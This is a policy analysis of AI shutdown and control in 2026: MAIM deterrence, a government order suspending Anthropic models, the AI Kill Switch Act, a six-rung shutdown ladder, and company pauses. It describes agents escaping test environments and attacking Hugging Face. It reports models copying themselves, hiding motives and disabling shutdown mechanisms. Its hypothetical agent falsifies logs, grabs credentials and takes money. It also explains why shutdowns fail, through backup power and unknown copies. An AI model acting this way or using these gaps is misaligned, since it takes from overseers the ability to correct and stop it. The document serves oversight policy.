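Delaney has tried to put numbers on the dispute. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is then about 25 percent. It would be 39 percent if each estimate were ten points higher, and 15 percent if each were ten points lower.

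These are one researcher's judgments, and the second is awkwardly defined. If China's threats worked perfectly, it would not have to attack, so MAIM would succeed without meeting that condition. The 25 percent is therefore closer to an estimate of the chance that sabotage will slow AI than of the chance that deterrence will work.

### Resilience without restricting AI

Mueller, who helped write RAND's early critique of MAIM, later proposed an alternative with Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to survive it and still be able to respond. Their aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

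Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also disperse and fortify AI facilities, improve cybersecurity and prepare society to function during disruptions. A state could begin much of this without a rival's consent, and most of it would still be useful if superintelligence never arrived.

Resilience and MAIM are difficult to combine. Mazarr wants data centers that can withstand sabotage, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja see heavy fortification as evidence that a state is trying to dominate. If the United States fortified its facilities to feel safer, a Chinese government that believed in MAIM might conclude that it had to attack before the fortifications were finished. AGI Rideout also does nothing to stop a dangerous training run, so the defenses would have to withstand whatever AI the run produced.

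### Multi-sovereign deterrence

Another proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, would extend MAIM by creating an international organization to control compute. The organization would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities, coordinate AI development there and adjust the permitted capabilities over time. It could withdraw access to chips and models. Each member state could also monitor the work and halt it, first through collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, by intervening alone.

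The national powers are partly meant to stop the organization, or a state that captured it, from becoming a tyrant. Concentrating the chips would also make compliance easier to check, which matters because secret programs can be enormous even when a treaty forbids them. The Soviet Union employed about 40,000 people on biological weapons after signing the convention that banned them, and Western governments learned the true scale only from defectors.

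Giving many states the power to intervene also makes mistakes more likely. If twenty members each had an independent 2 percent chance a year of acting on a false alarm, the chance of at least one doing so that year would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. The proposal would therefore be much safer if nearly all interventions used the off-switches, because a mistaken shutdown might waste some computing time, while a mistaken missile strike could start a war.

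It also requires the leading AI powers to give up control of their most valuable chips. Its supporters suggest that France, Britain and the European Union begin with a coalition that any country can join, and announce what would cause them to intervene. Without the United States and China, the coalition would control only a small share of the chips it was trying to regulate, and its warnings might look like threats.

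### Agents already running

MAIM threatens governments, which can weigh the loss of a data center and change course. An escaped agent has no government to negotiate for it, and punishing the country it came from would not stop it. The July 2026 attack would probably not have triggered MAIM anyway, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had not put them in charge of its research.

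The tools of sabotage could still be useful against a rogue AI running in a known foreign data center. Another state could disable the cooling or power, perhaps with the host government's permission, and stop every agent that depended on that site. Copies on stolen machines elsewhere would keep running, and some of those machines might be in the attacking country.

An escaped agent could also set off the conflict that MAIM is supposed to prevent. If a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese AI company from American servers, its actions would look much like the second or third step of the ladder. China might respond before the American company knew its agents had escaped. OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents with the July attack. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the American government would have had no explanation to offer during that week.

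## Shutdown by government order: Anthropic's suspended models, the AI Kill Switch Act and cutting the power

A government can give orders to AI companies on its own territory without sabotage or a treaty. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide within about a day. The department was apparently worried about people misusing the models; no AI had escaped. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

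The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic thought Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, so it gave access only to selected organizations, which could use it to strengthen their defenses. Fable, which had just come out, offered the public much of the same ability behind stronger safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. In it, the department told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department was using its export powers, and any foreign user would have needed an export license. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American. Its other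 models kept running.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable. The technique essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department about the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order.

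Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases. It still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and open process.

The suspension ended in stages. In late June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that he said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic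 had called the episode a misunderstanding, and neither side has published enough to show who was right.

Customers abroad lost both models through a decision their own governments had no part in. They also waited longer to regain Mythos, which at first returned only to vetted American organizations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Britain's AISI was running Mythos in tests by late July. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

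### What the order could reach

The order worked quickly because Anthropic obeyed it despite disputing the reason, and had not released the models' weights. The same order would not have worked on an open model. Customers' agents that relied on Fable or Mythos would have stopped working when Anthropic withdrew access.

The order also left a large gap because the letter, as Anthropic describes it, restricted who could use the models but did not forbid the company to run them. Its American staff could presumably have continued testing, and most of the 2026 incidents happened during testing. Export law is also poorly suited to an emergency in which an American company's agent attacks American networks from an American data center, because nothing has to be transferred to a foreigner.

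If the order was a mistake, it was at least reversible, since Fable's users regained access after 19 days.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government a shutdown power designed for AI. They complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to use export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). They also cited the Hugging Face break-in.

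Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a system counts as covered technology if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

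The amount of compute a developer can use and remain exempt depends on the price of renting chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $100 million rents a chip for 50 million hours. A chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would complete about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, nearly twice the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. If the price halved, the exempt amount would double.

Read literally, the revenue test exempts every new model, because a model that did not exist last year had no revenue then. Fable 5 would have been exempt in June 2026 unless DHS had counted revenue from earlier Claude models.

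Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. DHS could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, if it determined that one of the following had occurred outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
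- It did something its developer or operator did not intend that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights.

Only the second requires any harm, so DHS could in principle act on an early warning. The last is broad enough to cover much ordinary misbehavior. An agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a task faster might qualify, so the requirement for a proportionate response is important.

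The sponsors describe a power to slow systems down as well as stop them, but the bill's text supports this less directly. It includes throttling and disabling a single capability among the measures DHS must consider when it writes its rules, but it doesn't list throttling among the actions for emergency orders. Because an order "may include" the listed actions, DHS could probably order throttling too.

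A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore be shut down for a week before getting a decision. A company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

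Fines would run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company earning $36.5 billion a year from a model would take in $100 million a day, so it could pay the larger fine and keep most of its revenue. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fines.

### Whether the bill would have applied in June and July

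In their press release, the sponsors present the bill as an answer to both the June suspension and the July break-in, but the bill might not have applied to either.

The bill's triggers do not include a narrow jailbreak with no harmful result, so if Anthropic's account of June is correct, DHS would have had no grounds for an order. That may be a good thing, but it means the bill would not replace the power the Commerce Department used.

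It is less clear whether the bill would cover the July break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to outside customers, whereas the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, as taking place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

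An exemption makes sense because testers try to get models to resist shutdown, and without one every successful test would be a reportable incident. Congress could keep this protection and still cover escapes by exempting only behavior that stays inside the test environment. As written, the exemption also applies to the duty to report incidents within 15 days, so companies would not have to report the kind of incident that was most common in 2026. A separate bill from Moran would require developers to report security breaches to the Commerce Department, according to *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026).

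### Whether the switch would work

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and officials would check afterward through audits, inspections or operating records. DHS could not shut the system down itself. The bill does not require companies to test their shutdown systems before an emergency, although DHS could add such a requirement in its rules.

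This could matter even if the AI did nothing to resist, because a company carrying out a shutdown order could miss any copy of the model that isn't on its list of where the model is running. OpenAI took nine days to complete its list in July.

An AI might also resist being shut down. Semafor reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown mechanism. These attempts took place largely in tests, and a hosted model has much less control over its servers than its developer does. The bill partly addresses the problem by making interference with a shutdown a reason for an emergency order. But if the interference had worked, the company could no longer obey the order.

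Some people worry more about the official giving the order. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, says the bill's catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it suspended the company's models in June. The Defense Secretary had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and a judge had put the label on hold.

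That history makes Stan's worry reasonable, though it does not show that the suspension was a punishment. The bill would restrain officials more than export law did in June, since DHS would have to identify a specific incident, report to Congress and defend its decision in court. A wrongful shutdown could still last several days.

### Other bills and their prospects

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further in one respect. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This could let officials act before an incident, and perhaps halt tests of an unreleased model. But they would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, a standard the suspected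 jailbreak in June would hardly have met.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to advise organizations on how to find the AI agents on their systems, verify who built them and monitor what they do. It contains no shutdown power. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the bill in early September in response to a series of incidents with agents, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Records of these agents would be useful in an emergency, because nobody can switch off an agent they don't know about. However, NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and criminals would ignore them.

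| Bill | What it would allow or require | When | Latest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS orders a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system | After a listed incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary suspends or restricts development | On imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July, with Trahan proposing changes in November |
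| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST writes standards for tracking and controlling agents | No emergency power | Not formally introduced by mid-September, but on Kyler's list of bills before Congress in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced development | Pause lasts until a new federal department sets safeguards | Announced in September and also on Kyler's list |

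Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the weeks between the November election and the arrival of new members in January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it. His chances of getting a hearing have improved because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November. His press release cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI.

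The opposition comes from more senior politicians. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Lawmakers also disagree over whether the FRONTIER Act should override stricter state laws. As introduced, it would prevent states from adding certain obligations for AI developers. Lieu opposes that, and Trahan's proposed changes would let the stricter state laws stand.

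### Six rungs, with a power cut at the bottom

All these bills rely on a company that is willing and able to act. In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues examined what American officials could do without one, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power to an escaped AI fast enough.

They arrange the possible responses on a ladder, starting with the most precise and least costly:

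| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | Developer or the firm deploying the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
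| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the data center's landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the facility off from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

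The last step matters only if the earlier ones have failed. A developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to. The AI might have taken over the developer's own systems, or people might take too long to agree that it was out of control. An AI trying to keep running could cause all of these failures, for example by sending its operators false records and persuading or threatening anyone who became suspicious. Their probabilities therefore shouldn't be multiplied as if the failures were independent.

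Colgan and colleagues base their case on a mundane example rather than an AI that threatens civilization. They suggest that officials might disregard the legal obstacles in that kind of emergency. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. The developer's contract limits what the firm may build but gives the developer no way to switch off the result.

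Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account and starts taking money disguised as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent feeds it false logs.

The Kill Switch Act would probably fail here. The firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the agent, so DHS could not give it an emergency order. The developer is large enough to receive one, but shutting down its own copies would leave the firm's copy running. Some cloud companies that sell access to models might qualify, but a landlord that only rents out space and electricity would not. DHS could lower the revenue threshold when it revised the definitions, but it would have to do so before the emergency.

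### Finding the agent and cutting its power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including trouble locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating an agent is hard because it can run on so little hardware. In the example above, officials would have to trace the attacks to a particular firm, find out where it rented its machines and work out which part of the building they were in. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would be unlikely to work if the agent could move to another site before officials found it.

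Even when officials know where a data center is, backup power can keep it running after they cut its grid connection. In two recent events, data centers lost their grid connection and kept running. A power line near Washington also failed recently, and 3.1 gigawatts of data center demand disappeared from the grid in about 30 seconds as the sites switched to backup, according to the design company ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. The grid took 11 minutes to settle. Suddenly disconnecting many data centers might therefore disrupt everyone else's electricity while the data centers kept running.

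Some new data centers will hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that rely mainly on their own power plants, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. A utility has little to disconnect at such a site. When gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, the data center ran on diesel generators.

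Officials could stop fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data center at full load would need about 650,000 liters a day and would not last long without tanker trucks. But an agent might need only a tiny part of the building. Fourteen chips, enough to hold a model the size of Mistral Large 4, would draw about 14 kilowatts if each used one kilowatt, including cooling. Powering them would take about 90 liters of diesel a day, so 1,000 liters would last 11 days if someone turned off everything else.

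An engineer inside the building could still switch off both the grid supply and the generators. That is rung 4, and it requires the data center operator's cooperation or a court order. If companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route and the grid a weak fallback at best.

They criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to do it. This is only partly true of the Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to maintain working controls and lets officials check that they do. But those controls belong to rung 3, and the bill contains no procedure for entering a data center, disconnecting its networks or shutting off its generators.

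Cutting the power would still be useful as one safeguard among several. A breaker that an engineer operates by hand does not depend on the developer's software, so an AI that had corrupted that software could not keep the breaker closed. Officials would need to know in advance which sites can run frontier models, who can cut the power to each, and which judge to call at night. Most of that preparation would also help in an ordinary cyberattack.

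### Hospitals and businesses that depend on the model

A shutdown also cuts off people who have done nothing wrong. If a hospital uses a model to sort incoming patients, or a bank uses it to detect fraud, the service fails when the model stops. Cutting the power to a shared data center would be worse, because it would also stop other tenants' computers that have nothing to do with AI.

The customers of the hypothetical company that earns $100 million a day presumably get at least that much value from its model, so a one-day shutdown could do them as much economic damage as some of the incidents that would justify an order under the Kill Switch Act. The order may still be right if it would prevent more damage than it causes, but officials will rarely know in time how much it would prevent.

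The bill makes a full shutdown the last step. When DHS writes its rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, slowing a model or disabling one dangerous ability first, and moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. A hospital could probably manage with slower replies, or with an older model for a few days. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use its other models, and the infrastructure organizations that had been using Mythos got it back before anyone else.

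These measures depend on preparation that the bill encourages but does not guarantee. An older model has to be ready, with enough chips to serve everyone who suddenly needs it, and it may share the fault that caused the emergency. In July, for instance, OpenAI shut down the research model's whole family, which would have left no earlier version to fall back on. Critical services would be safer with a model from a different company or a way to work without AI for a while.

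Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that shutdown controls would be good for business because companies that can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in high-stakes industries. He may be right about controls that a company operates itself. But a hospital might be less willing to rely on an AI system if the government could order the company to shut it down at any hour, with only as much notice as is practicable.

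Customers will probably depend more on these models every year, so shutting one down will become more expensive and officials more reluctant to do it. Regular drills would show which services break while there is still time to fix them. For example, a company could arrange with a hospital to withdraw a model for an hour and see whether the staff can cope.

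## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and why companies asked for coordination

A company can also stop its own models without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. Each stopped only part of its work. Leaders of both companies now want common rules, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors.

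### What each company stopped

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. On August 18, many jobs were still waiting for stronger security.

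OpenAI also announced that day that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, while smaller runs tested the new safeguards. OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research".

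The September pause was wider. After an agent escaped its test environment on September 20, OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and blocked the training runs from accessing the internet.

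The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported separately on weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

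Anthropic reported in late August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November it postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

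| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July 20 | Research inference with code execution or internet-capable tools | Jobs resumed one by one under new controls | Varied by job |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Several weeks |
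| OpenAI, from September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Presumably less capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Presumably other training | Several weeks for the environments |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller research projects and existing models | At least six weeks |

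### What a company can do alone

The July and September measures were the most useful against agents already running, because they covered inference. Agents can also run during reinforcement learning, so the August pause would have stopped any agents in the affected runs. Anthropic's pretraining delay stopped no agents, because the model did not exist yet.

OpenAI has tried to make such stops faster. Under the rules it announced in August, its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. California alleges that OpenAI let the September 20 run continue for two hours after detecting the escape. If that is true and the alert concerned a critical security boundary, OpenAI broke its own rule about a month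 after publishing it.

These safeguards take a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, the equivalent of one extra chip for every five doing monitored work. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use that extra chip for research.

A pause also sets a company back further when progress is faster. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A rival with the same advantage would make about as much progress in six weeks as it would in 12 weeks without AI. Anthropic will not lose the full six weeks, because its smaller research projects are continuing.

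In its November 30 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It complains that it increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A rival considering a pause would have had the same difficulty with OpenAI, which reported in late October that it had resumed training at the start of that month.

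### The Pacing the Frontier statement

In July, 1,386 employees of the AI companies had described this problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could make capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone down together.

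The signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control how fast automated AI research advances. They do not ask for an immediate pause, say how fast development should go, or commit their employers to anything. This allows people who want a halt now to sign alongside people who hope these controls will never be needed.

This breadth helps explain the list of names, which includes Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. The page's roughly 100 personal comments show how differently people read the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and says survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind expects enormous benefits from the coming "intelligence explosion" and wants tools to pace only the riskiest capabilities.

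The signatories also disagree about where to begin. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government gets involved. Sutskever thinks the effort can succeed only if it is international, and warns that doing it badly could make things worse. Only a small minority of the signatories commented, so the comments show the range of opinion but not how many people hold each view.

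### Amodei's three steps

Amodei made the idea more specific on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack, and also that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

Amodei says a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack networks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes another year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

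He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
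3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step has advanced furthest. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

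Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter opposing such arrangements, arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of the promise. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. None of them is assigned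 to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was one of the main reasons Amodei gave for having evaluators.

Work on the second step has produced talks and proposals, but no company has announced a joint limit on its pace. On the third step, the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

### What a joint slowdown would need

In 2023, the paper *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a plan for AI developers to pause together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify its competitors, who would pause related work too. They would all study the problem and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper considered several ways to organize this, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a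 legal requirement.

The main difference from 2026 is that under Coordinated Pausing, one company's failure would have made the others pause too. Amodei comes close to this by saying every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, but he leaves each company to decide what that means. Coordinated Pausing would also have been hard to apply to the July attack, because OpenAI could not have notified anyone until it knew what its agents had done, and the agents did the damage during the kind of test meant to reveal the danger.

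Any joint slowdown needs a trigger that competitors interpret the same way. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, as *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports.

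Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Formally, where *N* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability the model gives to the whole text:

perplexity = *P*^(−1/*N*)

Pachocki admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, so the probability *P* it gives the passage is 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. A second model gives the passage the same probability but divides it into 800 tokens. Its perplexity is 2^(2000/800), or about 5.7, although it predicts the passage equally well. Measuring predictions per character would correct for this, but the companies would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data.

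Perplexity also does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The research model behind most of the July damage was dangerous partly because OpenAI had trained it for persistence and teamwork, and such training might not change a model's perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could allow a similar model.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Embedded evaluators could do the checking, but only if their agreements with every participating company covered it.

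A slowdown must also bind companies that refuse to join. If four leading developers slow down and a fifth does not, the fifth will soon have the most capable models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has not endorsed the call to slow down, and argues that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers will not buy dangerous products. That incentive is weaker when a model endangers someone other than the customer, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

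By November, Amodei had concluded that only a law could ensure wide compliance. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he argues one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before powerful new models help improve later ones. Under his proposal, authorities could also block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that these rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

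### Whether competition law allows it

Without such a law, companies that agree to slow down risk breaking the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. A federal law on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

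Antitrust concerns predate Amodei's essay. Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny could discourage companies from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly be beneficial. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one.

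Companies and officials often misunderstand each other because they mean different kinds of cooperation. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, replied that his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

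Lehane is probably right that antitrust law lets companies talk to one another. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which federal agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies could presumably warn one another about an escaped agent for the same reason. But the statement does not settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

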